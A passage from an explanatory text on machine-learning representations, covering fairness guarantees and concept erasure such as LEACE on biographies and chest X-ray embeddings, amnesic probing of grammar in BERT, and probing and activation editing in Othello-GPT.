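Because the classifier accepts some people and rejects others, we can choose members of one group whom it accepts and members of the other whom it rejects. In a population made up of only these people, the groups' acceptance rates are 100 and 0 percent. Therefore, no representation can guarantee equal acceptance rates in every population unless it is the same for everyone, which would make it useless.

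Lechner and colleagues conclude that the search for such general guarantees is "basically a futile effort". Their result does not contradict the total variation bound, because they allow the population to change in any way. Designers of earlier fair representations, they explain, had access to the population on which they would measure fairness. For smaller changes, the bound loosens gradually. If the distribution of R within each group moves by at most 0.03 in total variation, the bound on the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.11. A change in group sizes has no effect by itself, since the bound compares rates within each group. But the gap can grow if a different sort of person applies from one group, as might happen when an employer advertises a similar job elsewhere.

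The other condition is that the consumer has no other source of information about Z. Even a source that looks harmless can violate this condition, because two files can each be unrelated to group membership and still reveal every applicant's group when combined, as with the encrypted parity and the parity of its keys.

Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can be maximally unfair together even when each is perfectly fair for every possible classifier. Adding a feature can never reduce what a malicious user could do. If the user only wants accuracy, the same feature can make error rates more equal alongside some features and less equal alongside others. An auditor therefore has to examine all the consumer's inputs together.

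### Equal acceptance, unequal errors

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers acceptance rates, not error rates. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a loan, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. Suppose also that a classifier whose decisions are independent of group accepts 45 people from each. At best, it accepts 45 of the 60 who would repay in the first group and wrongly rejects the other 15, or a quarter of them. In the second group, it accepts all 30 who would repay and 15 who would default.

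The total error in this example is as low as it can be. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) show in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that if acceptance rates are equal, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' base rates. Here the base rates are 60 and 30 percent, so that minimum is 15 percent, which is the error rate in each group. In the census records that McNamara and colleagues used, 30.8 percent of men and 11.1 percent of women had high incomes, so exactly equal predictions would mean an error rate of at least 9.85 percent for men or for women.

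A stricter standard, equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. A perfect classifier always meets this standard, but a representation that allows perfect classifiers for two different tasks generally cannot guarantee it for every consumer. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of both loan repayment and job performance. A hostile bank could then decide loans by predicted job performance. Its decisions would satisfy equalized odds only if the share of good workers among people who repay were the same in both groups, and likewise among people who default. The same would have to hold with the two tasks swapped. Lechner and colleagues prove that these requirements force the groups to have equal base rates in both tasks, except in the trivial case where one task's labels are the reverse of the other's.

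*Fair Representation* (2021) offers a more positive interpretation of such results. It proves that a representation can satisfy seven notions of group fairness exactly, unless known conflicts between those notions rule this out, in which case it can still guarantee all of them approximately. The conflicts come from the definitions of fairness, so they also apply to fair representations.

### Equal averages

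Making the two distributions of R identical is difficult when R has hundreds of dimensions. A popular alternative aims only for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that this holds for all convex losses, including squared error and log loss, exactly when both groups have the same average representation.

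One direction of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average score cannot raise the expected loss. A linear predictor's average score for a group is its score for the group's average representation. So if every group has the same average representation, the replacement gives everyone the same score, and a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

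LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, equalizes the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, let d be the difference between their average representations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of R. The method replaces each vector x with

x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

The fraction measures how strongly x resembles one group, accounting for correlations between the components. The method multiplies d by this fraction and subtracts the result from x.

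Suppose μ is (0, 0), the groups differ by 2 in the first component only, and Σ has variances of 2 and a covariance of 1. The formula turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂), whereas deleting the direction d would give (0, x₂). LEACE keeps the part of the first component that can be predicted from the second. Its mean squared change is 1.5, compared with 2 for deletion.

Belrose and colleagues applied the method to BERT's representations of the online biographies, erasing gender before a linear classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the root mean square, across professions, of the gap between women's and men's true positive rates.

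| Representation and classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier to the erased representations brought back about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed. The refit did not change the representations, so gender was no more linearly decodable than before. The gap could return because linear guardedness does not limit differences in true positive rates, and refitting favoured weights that improved accuracy.

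### Four clusters

Linear guardedness also does not ensure equal acceptance rates, even for linear classifiers. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters. Equal numbers of people are at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and Z is the sign of the product of the two coordinates, so it is positive for the first and third clusters and negative for the other two. Both groups average (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded. No linear model that predicts Z has a lower log loss than a constant guess, which for two equal groups has a loss of 1 bit per person.

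A linear head with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) then assigns each person one of four labels. For a person at (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the head picks the first label. Each of the other clusters gets its own label in the same way. The label therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines Z. Linear models could get no usable information about Z from the original representation, but they can determine Z exactly from the head's label.

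The data processing inequality is intact, because R contained one full bit of information about Z all along. What increased is usable information, or V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It measures how far a chosen family of predictors V can reduce its log loss by using R:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R),

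where H_V(Z) is the lowest expected log loss without R and H_V(Z | R) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues' example is decrypting an intercepted message.

In the four-cluster example, the four scores are linear functions of R and contain no linearly usable information about Z. Choosing the largest score is the nonlinear step. Researchers overlooked this step when they argued that a language model's last layer, being linear, could not recover an erased attribute.

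Applying a single threshold is also a nonlinear step. The rule "accept if x₁ + x₂ > 1" accepts only the cluster at (1, 1), which is half of the group with positive Z and nobody from the other group, a gap of 50 percentage points. Used to predict Z, the rule is right for three of the four clusters. The average of x₁ + x₂ is 0 in both groups, as linear guardedness requires, but the scores are 2 and −2 in one group and all 0 in the other. Log loss does not reflect the rule's 75 percent accuracy, because a linear model that is confident about three clusters must be very wrong about the fourth.

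Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's yes-or-no decision is safe under a different assumption. They consider predictors that divide the data with a line and give confidence δ on one side and 1 − δ on the other. If no such predictor can extract ε bits of usable information about a binary attribute Z from R, then none can extract ε bits from the classifier's decision. This is because applying such a predictor to the decision is equivalent to applying another predictor of the same kind to R. The argument fails for classifiers with three or more labels, because they divide the data with several lines.

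The four clusters do not meet the theorem's assumption. With δ = 0.75, a constant guess from this family has an average loss of about 1.21 bits per person and the three-out-of-four rule has a loss of 0.81, so about 0.40 bits are usable. Equalizing averages, as LEACE does, is not enough by itself to satisfy the assumption.

A second version of the theorem uses accuracy and is easier to apply. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can guess Z with more than 50 + e percent accuracy, then no linear yes-or-no classifier can accept the two groups at rates that differ by more than 2e points. In the example, e is 25 and the gap is 50 points, the most the theorem allows. For a linear consumer with two possible answers, an auditor should therefore measure the best linear probe's accuracy rather than its loss.

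Ravfogel and colleagues used an earlier linear method to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. Linear classifiers that chose between two professions then revealed little about gender. To look for the worst case, the researchers trained classifiers whose labels were designed only to reveal gender. With four to eight labels, these classifiers recovered gender almost completely. A hostile consumer could therefore still extract gender, though an ordinary classifier of professions might reveal much less.

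### Chest X-rays and a known diagnosis

Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of medical images instead of the images, so that others can train classifiers on them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the attribute to be erased is correlated with the task. In its main example, the task W is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute Z is whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors use chest tubes to treat the condition, so a visible tube reveals past treatment.

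There are two ways to infer Z from the embedding. One is imputation, which uses only the diagnosis, since patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a tube. The other is conditional leakage, which uses whatever the embedding reveals about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosis has to accept imputation but may want to prevent conditional leakage.

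He and colleagues measure inference by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with a tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one, with ties counting as half. A score that guesses at random gets 0.5. Let β be the share of patients with Z = 1 who have the condition minus the share of patients with Z = 0 who have it. The highest AUROC possible from the diagnosis alone is

1/2 + |β|/2.

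Suppose 80 percent of patients with a tube have the condition and 20 percent of patients without a tube do, so that β = 0.6. If patients are scored by their diagnosis, a patient with a tube ranks above a patient without one when only the first has the condition, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tie with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, which adds 0.16. The total is 0.80, which matches the formula. An attack that exceeds this ceiling proves conditional leakage, but an attack below it does not rule it out.

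He and colleagues then prove that erasing Z from the whole population conflicts with preventing conditional leakage. Take any linear score, and suppose that it reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis on average, so that its mean is g₁ for all ill patients and g₀ for all healthy ones. Its means for patients with and without a tube then differ by

β (g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be 0, so if β is not 0, g₁ must equal g₀ and the score is useless for diagnosis. A globally guarded embedding must therefore either lose its linear signal about the diagnosis or keep some linear leakage within the diagnoses.

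Suppose β = 0.6 and the original scores average 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. Patients with a tube then average 0.8, and patients without one average 0.2. One way to equalize these averages is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.6. Ill patients with a tube now average 0.4, much closer to the 0 of healthy patients without one, so the erasure makes treated patients harder to diagnose.

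The conflict remains even under complete erasure. If R is fully independent of Z, and W and Z are correlated, any score computed from R that is informative about W must also depend on Z among patients with the same W. Even when W and Z are uncorrelated, R can be a single bit indicating whether they differ. That bit is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis W can work out Z from it. The data processing guarantee does not cover this case because the diagnosis is a second source of information.

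The researchers tested this on 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax. β was about 0.77 and the ceiling was 0.886. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest radiographs. The last column shows results for a variant of LEACE that He and colleagues designed to equalize the group averages within each diagnosis.

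| What a classifier infers | Original | LEACE | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings passed two common audits. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, but LEACE guarantees that score, so it is no evidence about new images. The attack on the embedding alone scored 0.804, below the ceiling, so the diagnosis could have explained all of it. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still identify tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. Linear attackers reached only 0.606, so most of this leakage was nonlinear.

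The linear classifier for pneumothorax lost 0.176, and 73 percent of the loss came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. Treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones before erasure and harder afterwards, as the theorem implies. The variant avoided about three quarters of the loss and left conditional leakage almost unchanged. But an auditor who looked only at the first row would have judged the variant worse than LEACE, because the variant is designed to leave the link between tubes and diagnosis in place.

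Another published method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute, made the attribute easier to recover. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised the AUROC of a neural network attacker by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original embeddings, across the three networks tested. The method requires the hospital to know each patient's Z, and the difference it subtracts includes the part that the diagnosis explains.

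The radiograph evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image networks. In each pair, one attribute, such as smiling, was the task and the other was the attribute to erase. After LEACE, the AUROC among people with the same task label was still between 0.860 and 0.900, and 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original conditional leakage remained.

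Most of these pairs were only weakly correlated, and knowing the task label made little difference to an attacker. On new images, linear attackers without the label scored 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks without it scored 0.863 to 0.903, so an ordinary nonlinear probe would have revealed the problem. The CelebA results are therefore mainly evidence against relying on linear erasure when the consumer may be nonlinear, and the radiographs are better evidence for auditing within each diagnosis. The variant outperformed LEACE only on strongly correlated pairs, and its advantage over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

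A nonlinear eraser would have to account for every way a network could combine the remaining components. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is intractable without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and selectively removing it would require detecting it first.

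## Grammar in BERT: information that is present and information that is used

In a finished language model, the system that consumes a representation already exists, so researchers can compare what the representation contains with what the rest of the model does with it. They have done this most thoroughly for grammar in BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words, without grammatical labels. BERT's last layer computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word in a sentence. The consumer of that vector is an output layer, which turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

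Probes usually find grammatical information in models like BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on the subject, and nearly a third of the results concerned BERT. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, although journals' preference for positive results may have raised the figure. This information includes each word's part of speech, the boundaries of phrases, and dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as "subject of".

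### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the safeguard of training probes on random labels, using ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

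| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and could learn meaningless tags almost as well. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and the word alone is a strong clue to its part of speech. Even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe reached 96.3 percent.

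*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give each word a single random tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. The best solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of any real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends on the probe alone. A linear probe reached 48.8 percent on such tags with the trained language model GPT-2 but only 35.8 percent after they randomised the model's weights, so selectivity measures the probe and the representation together.

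### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property that is useless for their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then froze each network and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

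For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8 percent after training on past-tense pairs only and 82.9 percent after training on the same number of mixed pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results were similar for probes that tested whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, probes for tense scored only 61 to 64 percent, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data. In an artificial task, the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though the task didn't require it. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

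If tense never varies during training, then training doesn't push the network to either use it or discard it. The experiment proves that a decodable property may be unnecessary for the task, but it doesn't measure how often a model ignores a property that does vary. Measuring that requires an intervention.

### Amnesic probing, step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the output layer could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, which gave one direction for each label. If the rows of a matrix W hold these directions, one can find a projection P such that

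W P h = 0

for every vector h, so that this probe no longer has anything to read. They then trained a new probe on the projected vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated the process until a new probe came within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. Finally, they fed the remaining vectors to BERT's unchanged output layer and counted how often its top-scoring word was correct.

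One round of removal is often not enough. Suppose nouns average (2, 1) and verbs average (−2, −1), and the first probe uses the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second probe can still tell apart. After the second round, both numbers are zero for every word, so anything else they encoded is also lost. As a control for this damage, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

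| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
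| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Word accuracy before any removal was 94.1 percent for the first three properties and 94.0 percent for the others, which came from a different dataset. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing that information did not lower word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probing accuracy does not imply that a later part of the network uses the information.

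Starting accuracy was high in these runs because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained, accuracy started at about 57 percent. Removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33.3 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6 percent. Removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, slightly more than the random control did, so removing them has strictly no effect only when the word is visible.

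The errors are better evidence of use than the fall in accuracy, because they are the kind that losing part-of-speech information should cause. With the word hidden, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, while random removal left it at 83.5 percent. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0 to 4.3 percent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

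### When removal does damage

The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing the probe's 738 directions lowered accuracy by 87 points, to 7.1 percent, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3 percent. Either removal leaves only 30 of the 768 dimensions, so nearly all of the fall would have happened whatever information the directions carried. The remaining 5 points may reflect the use of dependency labels.

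In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and fine-tuned the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3 percent for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had destroyed other information too. Even the full recovery for part of speech is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned output layer is a new consumer and may have learned to predict words from parts of the vector that the original did not use.

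### When removal does nothing

It is also unsafe to infer that a model doesn't use information because removing it does no damage. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested this inference on a task where they knew what the answer depended on. Each problem replaces a phrase in a sentence with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not imply "no animals bark". Whether the original sentence implies the new one depends on just two features: the relation between the phrases and the direction in which the context allows inferences.

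One RoBERTa model answered 79.8 percent of these problems correctly, and 80.1 percent after the researchers erased both features together. When they erased the answer itself, a probe's accuracy on the answer dropped from 78 to 41 percent, but the model still got 78.2 percent of the problems right. Erasing the answer lowered another RoBERTa model's accuracy by 16.5 points, so the method does not always fail. The two BERT models they tested provide little evidence about the effect of erasing the answer, because the procedure hardly changed how well a probe could read it.

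Rozanova and colleagues think the procedure removes too few directions when a property has only two or three labels and the vector is long and redundant. They describe the model's final classifier as linear. If so, it is a linear probe for the answer, and it works far better than the researchers' probe did after the erasure. Either the erasure missed directions that the classifier uses, or the classifier is not linear. Phrase boundaries in BERT also have only two labels, and Elazar and colleagues removed at most 52 of the last layer's 768 directions.

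Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse operation, keeping only the probe's directions. Accuracy rose much faster when they kept directions for the answer or for the relation between phrases than when they kept random directions. For the direction of inference, the advantage over random directions was too small to be conclusive.

BERT may also use a property before the last layer. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, with the word to be predicted hidden, and found the largest losses in the middle of the network, at layers 5 to 7, although the loss for phrase starts was small. The output layer may not need phrase boundaries because earlier layers have already used them to work out which word fits. Whether BERT "uses" the property therefore depends on where we divide the model into encoder and consumer.

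Later layers can rebuild a property that was removed from an early layer. With the word visible, the researchers removed coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on subsequent layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The removal took only the information a linear probe could read, and the later layers are not linear.

### Six properties

Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (rank correlation about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.871). With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have detected only an almost perfect relationship.

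The result also depends on how one scores the probes. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, 93.5 percent, but always guessing the most common label gives 86.1 percent. Ranking the six properties by how far the probe beats such a guess gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. That is still not significant, but it hardly supports the claim that probe performance and the loss are unrelated. The measure of importance also has a problem, because ranking the properties by loss gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties by importance.

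Li and colleagues avoided that problem in GPT-2 by removing the same number of attention heads, the components that move information between words, for each of five properties. They too concluded that probing accuracy does not reflect importance, but their rankings of the properties by probing accuracy and by importance have a correlation of 0.7. Part of speech came first for probing and third for importance, behind named entities and coreference, and the same properties came fourth and fifth in both rankings. Their intervention was also drastic. Removing 96 of the 144 heads at random raised the model's loss from 3.42 to 6.94, and choosing the heads by property raised it by only 0.1 to 0.7 more.

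### The repetition with more precise erasure

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. They compared the original procedure with mean projection and LEACE, which need to remove only one direction per label. Both methods make the labels' average vectors equal. In the example with nouns at (2, 1) and verbs at (−2, −1), mean projection does this by removing the direction (2, 1), and it leaves the perpendicular direction intact.

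| Word accuracy after removal | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, repeated | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

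Both new methods brought probe accuracy down to about the level of guessing or below. The loss in word accuracy from removing dependency labels shrank from 85 points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the original loss therefore came from removing other information along with the labels. But random removal now lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so the evidence that BERT's output layer uses these properties is stronger than before, even though the estimated effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels had caused the largest loss in the original study, but with the new methods removing fine-grained part of speech did.

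When the word was hidden, BERT's accuracy at predicting it fell from 57.0 percent to 34.2 percent after mean projection was used to remove fine-grained part of speech, and to 37.6 percent after LEACE was used instead. Random removal left accuracy above 56 percent. This is the strongest evidence in either study that BERT uses part of speech to predict words.

In the repeated runs of the original procedure, removing random directions did more harm than removing the probe's directions for two properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count this as a failure of the procedure, but random directions remove more of the space than an equal number of the probe's directions, which overlap. For dependency labels, the control removed 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves nothing. In the runs with hidden words, removing 738 of the probe's directions reduced the number of independent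 dimensions in the data by only 425.

The replication did not test phrase boundaries or named entities, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data. They expected no clear effect, but this is a guess. They also report only single runs, though they say other runs gave similar results. Even precise linear erasure can miss some of the ways BERT uses information, because choosing the highest-scoring word is a nonlinear step.

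### Comparing 32 models

If decodable properties were good predictors of behaviour, models with more easily decodable grammar in their representations should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3 but not BERT.

Their main probe tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. It learns a matrix B such that

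‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the tree.

The probe's score is the share of the correct links that one can reconstruct from these distances. A second probe used a restricted version of B, and a third predicted the word that each word depends on.

To measure behaviour, the researchers used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, such as "many girls insulted themselves" and "many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers then checked whether a model's probe score predicted the share of pairs it passed.

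A probe's success at reading syntax from a model did not reliably predict how well the model handled grammar. The main probe explained about 5 percent of the variation between models after adjustment (p = 0.117), and the probe that identified which word each word depends on explained none. Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns and their antecedents showed a significant relationship, with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that relationship, because a control probe designed to read word meaning rather than syntax predicted performance on irregular word forms.

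They also looked at individual sentences. For four difficult sets, they identified the link in the tree that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of these sets, for most models, either the probe got the link right and the model failed the pair, or the reverse, in roughly 40 to 60 percent of cases. Two unrelated outcomes would disagree half the time if either had an even chance of success. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the pairs the model passed than on the pairs it failed.

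The comparison between models is less decisive than the sentence-level results. An adjusted figure of 5 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Many of the models are also different sizes of the same design, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent ones would. The study covers only English, and the probes measure the whole tree, although the right choice in a pair may depend on one plural ending. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they cannot rule out that a model uses the tree information and fails for other reasons.

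Graichen and colleagues found the same mismatch in the wider literature. Probes succeed about equally often on all kinds of grammar, but the models' behaviour varies. On BLiMP, the median model scores above 85 percent on every type of agreement but below 75 percent on quantifiers and several other phenomena that involve meaning. Interventions could help to explain the difference, but only 19 percent of the studies they reviewed used them.

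### Probing for grammaticality itself

A probe for tree structure may measure the wrong property. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked instead for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Using sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, they subtracted the average vector of the ungrammatical examples from that of the grammatical ones. They tested the resulting direction on the 67 sets in BLiMP and counted it as working on a set if it beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points. It worked on 13.4 percent of the sets in the smallest of 25 models and on 94.0 percent in Qwen3-14B.

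They also checked that the direction did not merely track how probable a sentence is. When they fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

A model's choice between two sentences depends on their probabilities, which also reflect how common the words are and how plausible the event is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did, while the probabilities were more sensitive to plausibility. In Li and Kim's comparison on matched pairs, the probe's results ranged from 13.4 points worse than the probabilities to 6.9 points better, and improved relative to them as model size increased. Some phenomena were easier to detect with the probe in nearly every model, and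 others with the probabilities. Where the probe does better, someone who relied on it would overestimate how often the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

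## Othello boards, brackets and object counts: changing the activations to test a reading

Removing grammar from BERT gave uncertain results partly because nobody knows exactly which grammatical facts are needed to predict a hidden word. Board games and small puzzles avoid this problem because their rules determine what the right answer depends on. Researchers can change one fact encoded in the activations and work out beforehand how the output should change.

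### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from a list of the squares already played, such as C5 and F4, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on unseen games.

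Which moves are legal depends on the board, so the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cautions that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network's activations. But the same kind of probe misclassified about 26 percent of squares in an untrained network, so much of its accuracy must come from what the trained network learned.

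To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it one square at a time. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the board the probe reports, B′ is the desired board, L measures the mismatch between them, and α is the step size. They did this at the latest move, in five successive layers. Then they took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted every illegal move included and every legal move missed.

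In a thousand test cases with boards that could arise in play, the predictions had 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In a thousand with boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These results weigh against a common objection to such experiments, which is that edited activations may be unlike any that occur naturally, so the output may reflect damage. Damage alone would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular new board so consistently.

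The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to read each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so recovering the colour requires an exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right on 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent for one trained on black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the model's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer.

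| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after adjusting x with a nonlinear probe | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the probing experiments in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

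### Repairs and shortcuts

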